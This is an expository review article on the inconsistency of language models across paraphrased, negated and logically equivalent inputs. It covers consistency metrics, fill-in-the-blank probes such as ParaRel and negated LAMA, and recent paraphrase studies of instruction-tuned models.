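# Inconsistency of language models across paraphrased, negated and logically equivalent inputs

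## Kinds of equivalence and how consistency is measured

A language model is consistent when it gives the same answer to equivalent inputs and reverses its answer when the input is negated. For example, it should give the same answer whether someone asks which network a series premiered on or where it first aired.

Inconsistencies are easy to find in both older and newer language models. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports them in BERT and related models from 2018 and 2019. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports them in all five models tested in April 2026, including GPT-5.4. How serious they look depends on which inputs count as equivalent and how consistency is scored, and researchers have not agreed on either. *Consistency in Language Models*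 (2025), a survey of work since 2019, describes the published definitions as narrow and sometimes contradictory.

### From prompt to answer

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole sequence it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation until it picks a marker that ends the text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token near the start can change the rest of the answer. Two wordings of a question are different token sequences, and nothing in this procedure forces them to produce the same answer. Elazar and colleagues point out that nothing in pretraining aims at consistency either.

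A pretrained model is trained only to predict text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers instead. Researchers therefore usually give pretrained models a sentence to complete ("*Seinfeld* premiered on ...") and give instruction-tuned models a question.

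The choice of each token can involve chance. One setting, the temperature, governs how much. Above zero, the program draws tokens at random in line with their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. At zero it normally uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, write the rule as

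$$a_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, a_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens produced so far, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Consistency tests mostly use greedy decoding because it removes the deliberate randomness. If a new wording then brings a new answer, the wording is the natural suspect.

These tests compare a model's answers, not the probabilities it assigns to the questions. A sentence full of rare words is less probable than a plain sentence with the same meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) similarly argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect paraphrases to receive similar probabilities.

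### Extension, intension and grain

Two expressions can mean the same thing in a strict or a loose sense, and philosophers of language have terms for the levels. The extension of an expression is what it actually picks out. "The highest mountain on Earth" and "the mountain that Hillary and Tenzing climbed in 1953" have the same extension, Everest. The extension of a whole sentence is its truth value.

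The intension of an expression is what it picks out in each possible situation. The two descriptions of Everest differ in intension, since Hillary and Tenzing might have climbed something else. "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "You have a 60% chance of failing" have the same intension, because they are true in exactly the same possible situations. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hyperintensionality* (2021).

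Content is hyperintensional when it can differ between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible situations. "All woodchucks are woodchucks" and "All woodchucks are whistle-pigs" are true in the same situations because both names refer to the same kind of animal, but only the second can tell someone something new. A theory that defines content only by possible situations cannot represent this difference.

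Grain is how finely a theory or system distinguishes what sentences say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares grains by substitution. A concept X is finer than a concept Y if every swap that preserves truth under X also preserves it under Y, but some swap preserves truth under Y and not under X. Truth value alone gives a very coarse grain, with only two contents. The finest grain treats every difference in text as a difference in content, so "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" no longer say the same thing, which defeats the purpose of talking about meaning. Two concepts may also have grains that can't be ranked, because each allows a swap that the other rules out.

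The substitution test applies to language models with little modification. An evaluator swaps one expression for another, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, and checks whether the answer changes.

### The alterations used in tests

Researchers use five main kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | Original | Altered version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Is a woodchuck a rodent? | QUESTION: is a woodchuck a rodent ? | Unchanged |
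| Synonym or syntactic change | Which network first aired *Seinfeld*? | *Seinfeld* premiered on which network? | Unchanged |
| Another name for the same thing | Is a woodchuck a rodent? | Is a whistle-pig a rodent? | Unchanged |
| Logically equivalent restatement | If the alarm is on, the door is locked. The alarm is on. Is the door locked? | If the door is not locked, the alarm is not on. The alarm is on. Is the door locked? | Unchanged |
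| Negation | Is it true that cats are mammals? | Is it false that cats are mammals? | Reversed |

Formatting changes affect layout, capitalization and punctuation, and typos belong in the same category. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates such edits, focuses on ones a real user could make by accident. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) distinguishes these changes from changes of content, using "sensitivity" for the effect of spurious variation and "consistency" for agreement across paraphrases.

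Ordinary paraphrases use synonyms and new sentence structures. Exact synonyms are rare, so Elazar and colleagues use "quasi-paraphrases", a looser notion under which two phrasings count as equivalent if they serve the same purpose. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model produce paraphrases by reordering clauses, switching between active and passive voice, or adopting a tone such as formal or casual.

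Swapping one name for another adds a difficulty, because the model must have learned that both names refer to the same thing. It may answer a question about whistle-pigs wrongly simply because it hasn't learned the word. After a phrase such as "Lois believes that", swapping two names for the same person can also change whether the sentence is true, so the answer may rightly change.

Two sentences are logically equivalent if their form alone guarantees that they are true in exactly the same cases. The alarm example uses the contrapositive, which turns "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P". Another standard rewrite is double negation, which turns "P" into "it is not the case that not P". Gu and Chen favour such rewrites because each one isolates a single logical operation, so a failure points to its likely cause. A free paraphrase changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which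 change is likely to have caused a failure.

Negating a claim changes its meaning, so a "yes" should become a "no". But if the options include "cannot be determined", that answer should stay the same, because facts that don't settle a claim don't settle its negation either.

### Too fine and too coarse

A model can make two opposite errors. It can treat equivalent inputs as different, for instance by answering a question correctly but its paraphrase incorrectly, or it can treat different inputs as the same. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an example of the second error, in which LLaMa-2 70b, a 2023 model, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". The second question is somewhat ambiguous, because English speakers often use this form to press for agreement, and "yes" is then a fair reply. "Is it false that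 an albatross is an organism?" avoids the problem.

The distinction between oversensitivity and overstability is older than chat models. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) describes automatic essay graders whose marks changed too much after slight edits and too little after edits that made the essay hard to understand.

A test that only rewords inputs in ways that should preserve the answer can only detect when a model changes its answer wrongly. A program that always replies "yes" is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but fails on every negated pair. Elazar and colleagues include a similar baseline that always predicts the most common answer for a type of fact. It scores 100% on consistency and 23% on accuracy.

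Stable answers can also be wrong for less contrived reasons. Flouro and Chadwick, who work at a company that compresses models, report that a pruned version of Qwen3-0.6B named the sun as the largest planet in six out of ten wordings of the question, while the unpruned model's answers varied among Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others. The pruned model was more consistent on this question, but that is no reason to prefer its wrong answer.

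### The measures

Suppose a model is asked one question in $n$ wordings, including the original. Let $c$ be the number of wordings it answers correctly, and let $m_a$ be the number to which it answers $a$. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Australia in six wordings and answers "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" twice, then $n = 6$, $c = 4$, $m_{\text{Canberra}} = 4$ and $m_{\text{Sydney}} = 2$.

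| Measure | Formula for one question | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | $c / n$ | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | $\max_a m_a / n$ | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Pairwise agreement | $\sum_a m_a(m_a - 1) \, / \, n(n - 1)$ | (12 + 2)/30 = 7/15 ≈ 0.47 |
| Correct-on-any | 1 if $c \geq 1$, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Correct-on-all | 1 if $c = n$, otherwise 0 | 0 |

A test's score is the mean of its questions' scores. Correct-on-any is therefore the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording, and correct-on-all is the share it gets right in every wording.

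Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs of different wordings that receive the same answer. Six wordings form 15 pairs. Both answers are "Canberra" in six of those pairs and "Sydney" in one, so agreement is 7/15. If the two wrong answers had been "Sydney" and "Melbourne", agreement would drop to 6/15, but the other four measures would not change.

Average accuracy and agreement with the most common answer are equal here only because the most common answer is right. If four answers were Sydney and two were Canberra, average accuracy would fall to 0.33 and both agreement scores would stay the same. Agreement measures are easier to apply because they need no answer key, but they can't show whether the answers are correct.

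Small differences in definition can change a consistency score considerably. Elazar and colleagues count the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of distinct wordings, as in the table. Faghih and colleagues instead compute the chance that two independent draws disagree, and the same wording can be drawn twice. For the six answers in the Canberra example, agreement is $(4/6)^2 + (2/6)^2 = 5/9$, or 0.56, with independent draws and 0.47 with distinct pairs. Scoring answers only as "correct" or "incorrect" counts Sydney and Melbourne as agreeing, so Faghih and colleagues score their mathematics questions both by correctness and by the answer itself. Exact matching can count compatible answers as disagreeing. Elazar and colleagues note that a city and its country are compatible answers to a question about a birthplace.

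The names of the measures also vary. Agreement with the most common answer is called "mode share" in Faghih and colleagues and "paraphrase consistency" in Flouro and Chadwick. *POSIX* (2024) mentions an older statistic, the variation ratio, which is one minus the same quantity. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "consistency rate" and "response consistency" among other measures of agreement. *RoParQ* (2025) instead computes the standard deviation of accuracy across the paraphrases of each question, averages it over questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. This score has no upper limit, and a model that answers every paraphrase incorrectly scores very well on it.

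Family consistency extends correct-on-all to sets that contain negations. Gu and Chen define a family as a base question with four reformulations, each with its own correct answer. With $N$ families, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=0}^{4} \mathbf{1}(a_{ij} = y_{ij})$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the model's answer to version $j$ of family $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the correct answer to that version, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. One miss in five makes the product zero. Because the formula compares each answer with its own key, a model earns credit on a negated question only by reversing its answer, and the "yes to everything" program scores zero on any family with a negated yes-or-no question in it.

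None of these figures shows the direction of change. A flip is a change between a correct and an incorrect answer caused by rewording alone, and flips in opposite directions can cancel out. If rewording turns ten answers out of a hundred from correct to incorrect and ten others from incorrect to correct, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. *The Wording Effect* (2026) counts the two directions separately, and *perturber* gives an example in which word swaps barely change net accuracy but change dozens of answers.

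### What chance alone does to joint scores

A joint score such as family consistency falls below accuracy even if rewording makes the questions no harder, because the model must get every question in a family right. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on each of five questions and its errors are independent. It gets all five right with probability $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$, so about 14% of families fail even though the model has no particular weakness with contrapositives or negation.

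Errors are seldom independent, since a question that is hard in one wording tends to be hard in the others. If a model is 97% accurate on each version, its family consistency can range from 85%, if no two errors fall in the same family, to 97%, if all the errors fall in the same families. If the figure is below 85%, the model's accuracy must be below 97% on at least one of the reformulations. A sensible baseline for independent errors is therefore the product of the model's accuracies on the separate versions, rather than its accuracy on the original question.

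Correct-on-any has the opposite bias. A model that has an independent 20% chance of being right on each of nine wordings will be right on at least one of them 87% of the time. Faghih and colleagues treat the measure as a sign of latent knowledge because they argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer is free text. Someone guessing the capital of France, for example, could name any of thousands of cities. In practice, a model that half-knows a subject is choosing among a few plausible answers, so luck probably matters more than they allow. Their interpretation fails for yes-or-no questions, where random guessing on six wordings gives at least one correct answer 98% of the time.

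Agreement scores also need a chance baseline. If a model answered six wordings of a yes-or-no question by coin toss, on average about 66% of its answers would match its most common answer. The 0.67 in the Canberra example shows some stability because that question has many possible answers, but on a yes-or-no question it would be about what chance produces.

### Meaning drift and sampling noise

Meaning drift occurs when a supposed paraphrase changes the question, making a different answer legitimate. For example, a model that names the Nile as the longest river in Africa and the Congo as the biggest should not be marked down, since the Nile is longer and the Congo carries more water. *The Wording Effect* warns that robustness tests often fail to preserve the correct answer.

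Researchers use several filters to catch paraphrases that change the original meaning. Faghih and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini and discarded near-copies of the original. They then used the same model to check that each candidate asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this pipeline in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Gu and Chen audited their families by hand but did not formally measure agreement between reviewers.

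Even a low rate of drift can affect many joint scores, because each score covers a whole set of paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human reviewers agreed in 92.4% of cases, and each problem had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement marked real drift and the drift fell at random, nearly half of the sets would contain at least one altered question. This estimate is pessimistic, since reviewers make mistakes and a slightly altered question often keeps its answer. Faghih and colleagues also repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge that had to agree with the first. The share of problems on which the original answer differed from the majority answer fell only from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B, but from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Drift therefore seems to explain little of the instability in LLaMA-3 8B, but possibly a good part of the much smaller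 instability in GPT-4.1-mini.

Sampling noise is the other rival explanation. If the same wording can produce different answers on two runs, an answer that changes after rewording may not have changed because of the rewording. Greedy decoding is meant to prevent differences between runs, but they can still occur, so Flouro and Chadwick go too far when they write that it removes sampling noise entirely and that any remaining variation must lie in the model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how these differences arise. Computers round the results of long sums, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the machine handles together. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, a difference in the last digit can decide between them.

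*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a single prompt to Qwen3-8B. When the prompt was run in a batch of eight identical copies, the greedy output diverged at the 58th token from the output produced when it was run alone. The outputs from three other batch arrangements matched the solo output. A single prompt shows only that the effect can occur. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also identifies the number of processors and the hardware version as causes. Some models, including o4-mini, have no temperature setting, so researchers cannot request greedy decoding.

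Repeating the same wording and measuring how often the answers disagree helps separate the effect of wording from random variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) made this comparison at a temperature of 0.7 and found that different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated samples of one wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated samples. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on a fact quiz where it got only about 1% of questions right, which left little room for correctness to vary. Repeated greedy runs of one wording still differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, so a flip rate of 2% or 3% can't be attributed to wording without a repeat-run control.

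*Brittlebench* (2026) puts the same comparison into a formula that splits the variance of a model's scores into three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

The item term reflects how hard each question is, the wording term reflects how much the score shifts between versions of one question, and the run term reflects how much it shifts when the same wording is run again. Only repeated runs can separate the wording and run terms. Meaning drift between versions is counted in the wording term, and repeated runs cannot remove it.

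## Fill-in-the-blank tests of pretrained models

Much of the early evidence of inconsistency comes from asking pretrained models to fill in a blank in a sentence. The main tests date from 2019 to 2023. Newer models have beaten most of the scores, but they still make both kinds of error these tests found.

### From a fact to a gap

A cloze test asks for the word missing from a sentence. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces the method to a 1953 paper by Taylor. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues used it to find out which facts a model had learned in pretraining. For their test set, LAMA, they took facts from databases, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation they used a template such as "[X] was born in [Y]", inserted the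 subject and left the object blank.

Fill-in-the-blank tests suit BERT, a 2018 model trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text. In a single step, BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. The evaluator then takes the most probable token from a set of permitted answers.

BERT-large correctly completed 32.3% of the LAMA facts drawn from the Wikidata database. Petroni and colleagues used one template per relation and acknowledged that other templates could produce higher or lower scores. They therefore argued that the score was a lower bound on what the model knew. That argument is reasonable, but a single template can't show whether the model answers consistently when the wording changes.

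### ParaRel

ParaRel, a test set that Elazar and colleagues built in 2021, provides more than one wording for each relation. It has 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. The team began with LAMA's templates and added the correct paraphrases from an older, automatically generated collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing a known subject and object, extracted further patterns by hand, and wrote some of their own. Two more experts corrected the patterns and discarded any they could not agree on. Finally, graduate students judged 156 of the paraphrases and 61 deliberate mismatches. They agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the mismatches.

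Consistency scores use only the 31 relations that allow one correct object per subject. A country can border several others, so two different answers about borders may both be right. The model chooses only among objects that occur with the relation in the data, such as cities for birthplaces. Otherwise it might complete "originally aired on" with "TV", which is reasonable English but doesn't name a network. Restricting the answers makes the test easier, so the scores below probably overstate the models' consistency.

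| Model | Accuracy on LAMA's pattern | Pairwise agreement | Correct in every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018) | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2019) | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

BERT-large gave different answers to two wordings of the same fact about four times in ten. For the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, it answered Amsterdam after "was born in", Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg in "is a ...-born person". It got 65.7% of facts right with at least one wording, more than twice the share it got right with every wording. Some of the 65.7% will be lucky guesses, since the lists of permitted answers can be short.

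Agreement varied by relation. BERT-large reached 92% on which country a city is the capital of, but only 44% on who owns something. Agreement also depended on the kind of rewording. It was 67.5% when two patterns differed only in syntax, and 78.7% when they kept the same words and the same grammatical link between subject and object, and differed only in word order or tense. Many of these word-order and tense changes are minimal, although a change of tense can change the answer, since a company's present owner may not be its past owner.

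Models are inconsistent partly because they don't know some of the facts being tested. A cloze test forces them to answer anyway, and their guesses can easily differ between paraphrases. On facts it never got right, BERT-large gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 48.1% of pairs. On facts it got right at least once, this rose to 65.2%, but its answers still differed in about a third of pairs.

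### Training BERT to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues also tried to train the inconsistency away. Their consistency loss compares a model's predictions for every pair of patterns that express the same fact:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D_{KL}(Q_n \parallel Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \parallel Q_n) \right]$$

Here $Q_n$ is the probability distribution over the permitted answers for pattern $n$, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero when all patterns produce the same distribution. It compares whole distributions because the top answer changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The full training loss is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_{MLM}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{MLM}$ is BERT's ordinary gap-filling loss, applied to the patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_c$.

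The team trained BERT-base, the smaller version, on three relations and tested it on 25 others.

| Extra training | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Correct in every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Gap-filling loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

The improvement carried over to relations outside the training set, which is encouraging given how little data the model trained on. But training on the patterns alone, without the consistency loss, produced nearly half of the 5.8-point gain in agreement. The combined training also brought no gain on paraphrased questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The last row shows the danger of rewarding only agreement, since the model became much more consistent but lost most of its factual knowledge.

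### Birds can fly, and birds cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, made the opposite kind of change. They inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences, which produced 42,867 negated ones, and compared the models' answers before and after. These are some of BERT-large's top three choices:

| Sentence | Original | Negated |
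|---|---|---|
| Birds can/cannot ... | fly, sing, talk | fly, sing, speak |
| A beagle is/is not a type of ... | dog, animal, pigeon | dog, horse, animal |
| Lexus is/is not owned by ... | Toyota, Renault, Nissan | Ferrari, Fiat, BMW |

BERT-large gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot" than after "can". On the 20,006 Wikidata facts with one correct object per subject, its top answer stayed the same under negation 45.0% of the time. For ELMo 5.5B, also from 2018, the figure was 89.4%. The rest of BERT-large's ranking also changed little, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the original and negated sentences. For most relations, changing the subject of a sentence, such as replacing Einstein with Newton in a sentence about a birthplace, would change the ranking more than inserting "not" would.

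A changed answer is weaker evidence that a model understands negation than a repeated answer is that it doesn't. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes the usual scoring rule for negated LAMA, which counts any token except the original answer as correct. "Einstein was not born in" has thousands of true completions, but a nonsensical one also passes. When a relation has several correct objects, even a false completion can pass. If a model completes "Greece borders" with "Albania" and "Greece does not border" with "Bulgaria", the second answer counts as correct even though Greece borders Bulgaria.

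*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing two fixed completions. It used 72 simple sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". Both versions of BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negative ones, so they preferred "bird" to "tree" even after "A robin is not a".

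Ettinger's second set of 16 items gives reason to doubt that the 0% reflects total insensitivity to negation. The original experimenters had written some of these items to resemble things people would actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". On those, BERT-large preferred the true completion in 75% of affirmative sentences and 100% of negative ones. On the less natural items it again scored 0% under negation. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were closer to common training text. People seldom have reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so it is reasonable for a text predictor to give that sentence a low probability. Whether a model should respond to wording in this way is a question for the section on the grain of meaning.

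Kassner and Schütze tested whether the rarity of negation was the whole explanation by training BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language. The corpus had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 subjects, and groups of subjects shared properties, so the model could work out sentences it had not seen. It got 90% of the training sentences right but only 20% of the held-out ones. After further training to label sentences true or false, it scored 100% on the held-out sentences. The architecture could therefore learn negation on this small scale, but gap-filling alone taught it mostly to memorize, even when negative sentences were as common as positive ones.

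BERT-large therefore distinguished between the paraphrases "premiered on" and "originally aired on" but treated "can" and "cannot" alike. Neither too much nor too little sensitivity to wording explains both errors. More likely, its answers depended on which words tend to occur together. Changing the verb phrase can make different texts relevant, while adding "not" keeps the subject and the words that usually occur with it.

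Another experiment by Kassner and Schütze supports this account. They took statements that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a misleading word in front of each. For example, adding "Talk?" before "Birds can ..." changed the answer from "fly" to "talk". When the misleading word was one the model already ranked highly, accuracy on the large Wikidata group fell from 100% to about 40%.

### Bigger models and models that look things up

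In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) repeated the ParaRel test on much larger models. They first removed subjects that had more than one listed answer, such as the SNES-CD, a games console credited to both Sony and Nintendo. They also dropped the relation for official languages, because many countries have several. That left 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

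They then compared LLaMA, a family of pretrained models from 2023, with Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages before each answer.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Correct in every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base | 330 million | 80% | 74% | 42% |
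| Atlas-large | 880 million | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger raised agreement by four points. Atlas-base did better still with a small fraction of the parameters, although parameter counts exclude the library of passages it retrieves from. Without passages, Atlas-base fell to 60% agreement and 41% accuracy. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of retrieval because Atlas was not trained to work without passages. However, T5-base, the model Atlas-base was built from, scored almost the same as Atlas-base without passages.

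Retrieval could improve consistency because the passages are relevant or because they are the same for every wording. Hagström and colleagues separated the two explanations by using the same passages for all paraphrases of a fact. Agreement rose from 74% to 79% with relevant passages but dropped to 61% with passages about a different subject, so keeping the passages constant helped only when they were relevant. Even then, about a fifth of the pairs disagreed, and only the wording of the query could have caused the disagreement.

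### Grammar, answer length and word frequency

Some of this inconsistency comes from the test itself. Filling templates automatically produces awkward sentences, and a model trained to predict text may choose the word that reads best over the word that is true. Hagström and colleagues compared agreement with and without several such problems. Their results for LLaMA-65B were:

| Problem | Example | Agreement with the problem | Agreement without it |
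|---|---|---|---|
| Both templates are awkward | Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh | 39% | 77% |
| The correct answer is awkward | Solar Mass is named after Sun | 43% | 68% |
| Permitted answers overlap | Glasgow and Scotland as birthplaces | 67% | 74% |
| The subject contains the answer | Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia | 86% | 76% |

The first three problems make a model look less consistent than it is, while the fourth makes it look more consistent, because copying a word from the subject gives the same answer in any wording. The rows cover different relations, and some cover only a few, so they can't be combined to estimate what share of inconsistency the format causes overall. In the first row, agreement on the six relations with awkward templates was still only 77% when both templates were idiomatic, which suggests that awkward wording explains only part of the inconsistency.

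Differences in grammar or meaning between prompts can also make different answers legitimate. Ettinger found that BERT-large continued "A hammer is a" with words such as "tool" and "A hammer is an" with words such as "object", because the article restricts the first letter of the next word. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which extends the ParaRel design to other languages, pairs "was born in" with "is originally from", but someone born during a parent's posting abroad may not be originally from their place of birth.

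Answer length is another difficulty. BERT fills each gap with one token, so LAMA and ParaRel exclude answers that need more. This removes many names and favours common words, which are more likely to have their own token. A left-to-right model can produce longer answers, but an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so short answers have an advantage unless the evaluator corrects for length. Petroni and colleagues avoided longer answers partly because the choice of correction would affect the scores.

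The same team found that, even among single-token objects, BERT-large did better on facts whose objects appeared more often in its training text. The frequency of the subject made no such difference. The models Ettinger tested often completed "A daisy is a" with "daisy", which is true but uninformative and counted as an error. The right category was still among their top five choices every time.

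Fill-in-the-blank tests provide good evidence that a small change in wording can change a model's prediction, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks a fact. They can't show how the model would behave after being trained to answer questions.

### Results that later models have overtaken

The 2021 study's ranking of models is out of date. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT beat RoBERTa because Wikipedia made up a larger share of its training text, and they warned that bigger models with more data would not always do better. In the 2023 comparison, LLaMA, which was trained on over a trillion tokens from many sources, beat BERT-large on every measure. BERT's score of about 60% should no longer be taken to represent language models in general, and the LLaMA and Atlas scores are already three years old.

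Newer models are also inconsistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested varied their answers across paraphrased benchmark questions, and that even the most consistent models varied sometimes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) finds that open and commercial models changed their answers under negation in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, while BERT-large changed its top answer on 55% of the large Wikidata group. The prompts differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but they give no reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

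## Paraphrase tests of instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned models can answer complete questions in their own words, so researchers no longer need fill-in-the-blank templates, which complicated earlier tests with awkward sentences and one-token answers. These models still change their answers when a question is reworded, though the strongest models do this much less often. Part of the measured change comes from paraphrases that alter what the question asks and from the scoring.

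### The main study of free-text answers

In 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They randomly sampled questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA, 989 problems from GSM8K and 152 harder mathematics problems from MATH-500.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team filtered and checked them as described earlier. The models answered with greedy decoding. On the two factual benchmarks, four of the 13 models also judged each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A label counted only if at least three of the four agreed.

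### Steady averages, changing answers

Rewording had little effect on average scores. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of the original questions right and averaged 73.7% across all wordings. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% and 18.3%. Results on individual questions varied much more. GPT-4.1 answered 85.7% of them correctly in at least one wording but only 58.5% in every wording, so its correctness depended on the wording for 27% of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding figures were 37.4% and 7.0%.

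Faghih and colleagues also measure the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the label of the original answer differs from the most common label across all wordings. A switch from "incorrect" to "not attempted" counts as a mismatch, even though neither answer is correct. The last column shows how many mismatches changed correctness, calculated from their flip rates.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common label | Label differs | Correctness differs |
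|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 1.1% |

In the second row, the paper's most striking case, accuracy did not change, yet the label changed on almost a quarter of the questions. About half of those changes were flips, which cancelled out because equal numbers went each way. The other half were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, such switches made up nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's instability. Whether a model admits ignorance or invents an answer matters to users, but that is a different problem from failing to recall a fact when the question is reworded.

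The mathematics results need more caution. On GSM8K, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across wordings than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, even though their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. Altered problems probably explain part of the drop, since strong and weak models alike would fail on a paraphrase that loses a number or a condition. The models may also have memorized the published problems in training. Faghih and colleagues reply that models also solve paraphrases after failing on the original, which memorization can't explain. That shows memorization isn't the only cause, but it could still contribute.

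The paper also gives two figures for the share of GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in every paraphrase, 70.0% and 87.2%. Only the lower one is consistent with the paper's other results. It would mean that the model got some versions right and others wrong on about a quarter of the problems, though paraphrases that changed the problem could account for much of that.

### Size and long reasoning

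The six Qwen3 models differ mainly in size, and each can run with or without long reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. These are their mismatch rates, with the rate under long reasoning after the slash:

| Parameters | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 9.1% / 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% | 21.8% / 13.7% |
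| 4 billion | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 16.3% / 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% | 16.3% / 19.2% |
| 32 billion | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 15.0% / 20.5% |

Larger models were generally more stable on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and reasoning helped at every size. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning runs cover fewer questions (275 instead of 388 for the largest model on TruthfulQA).

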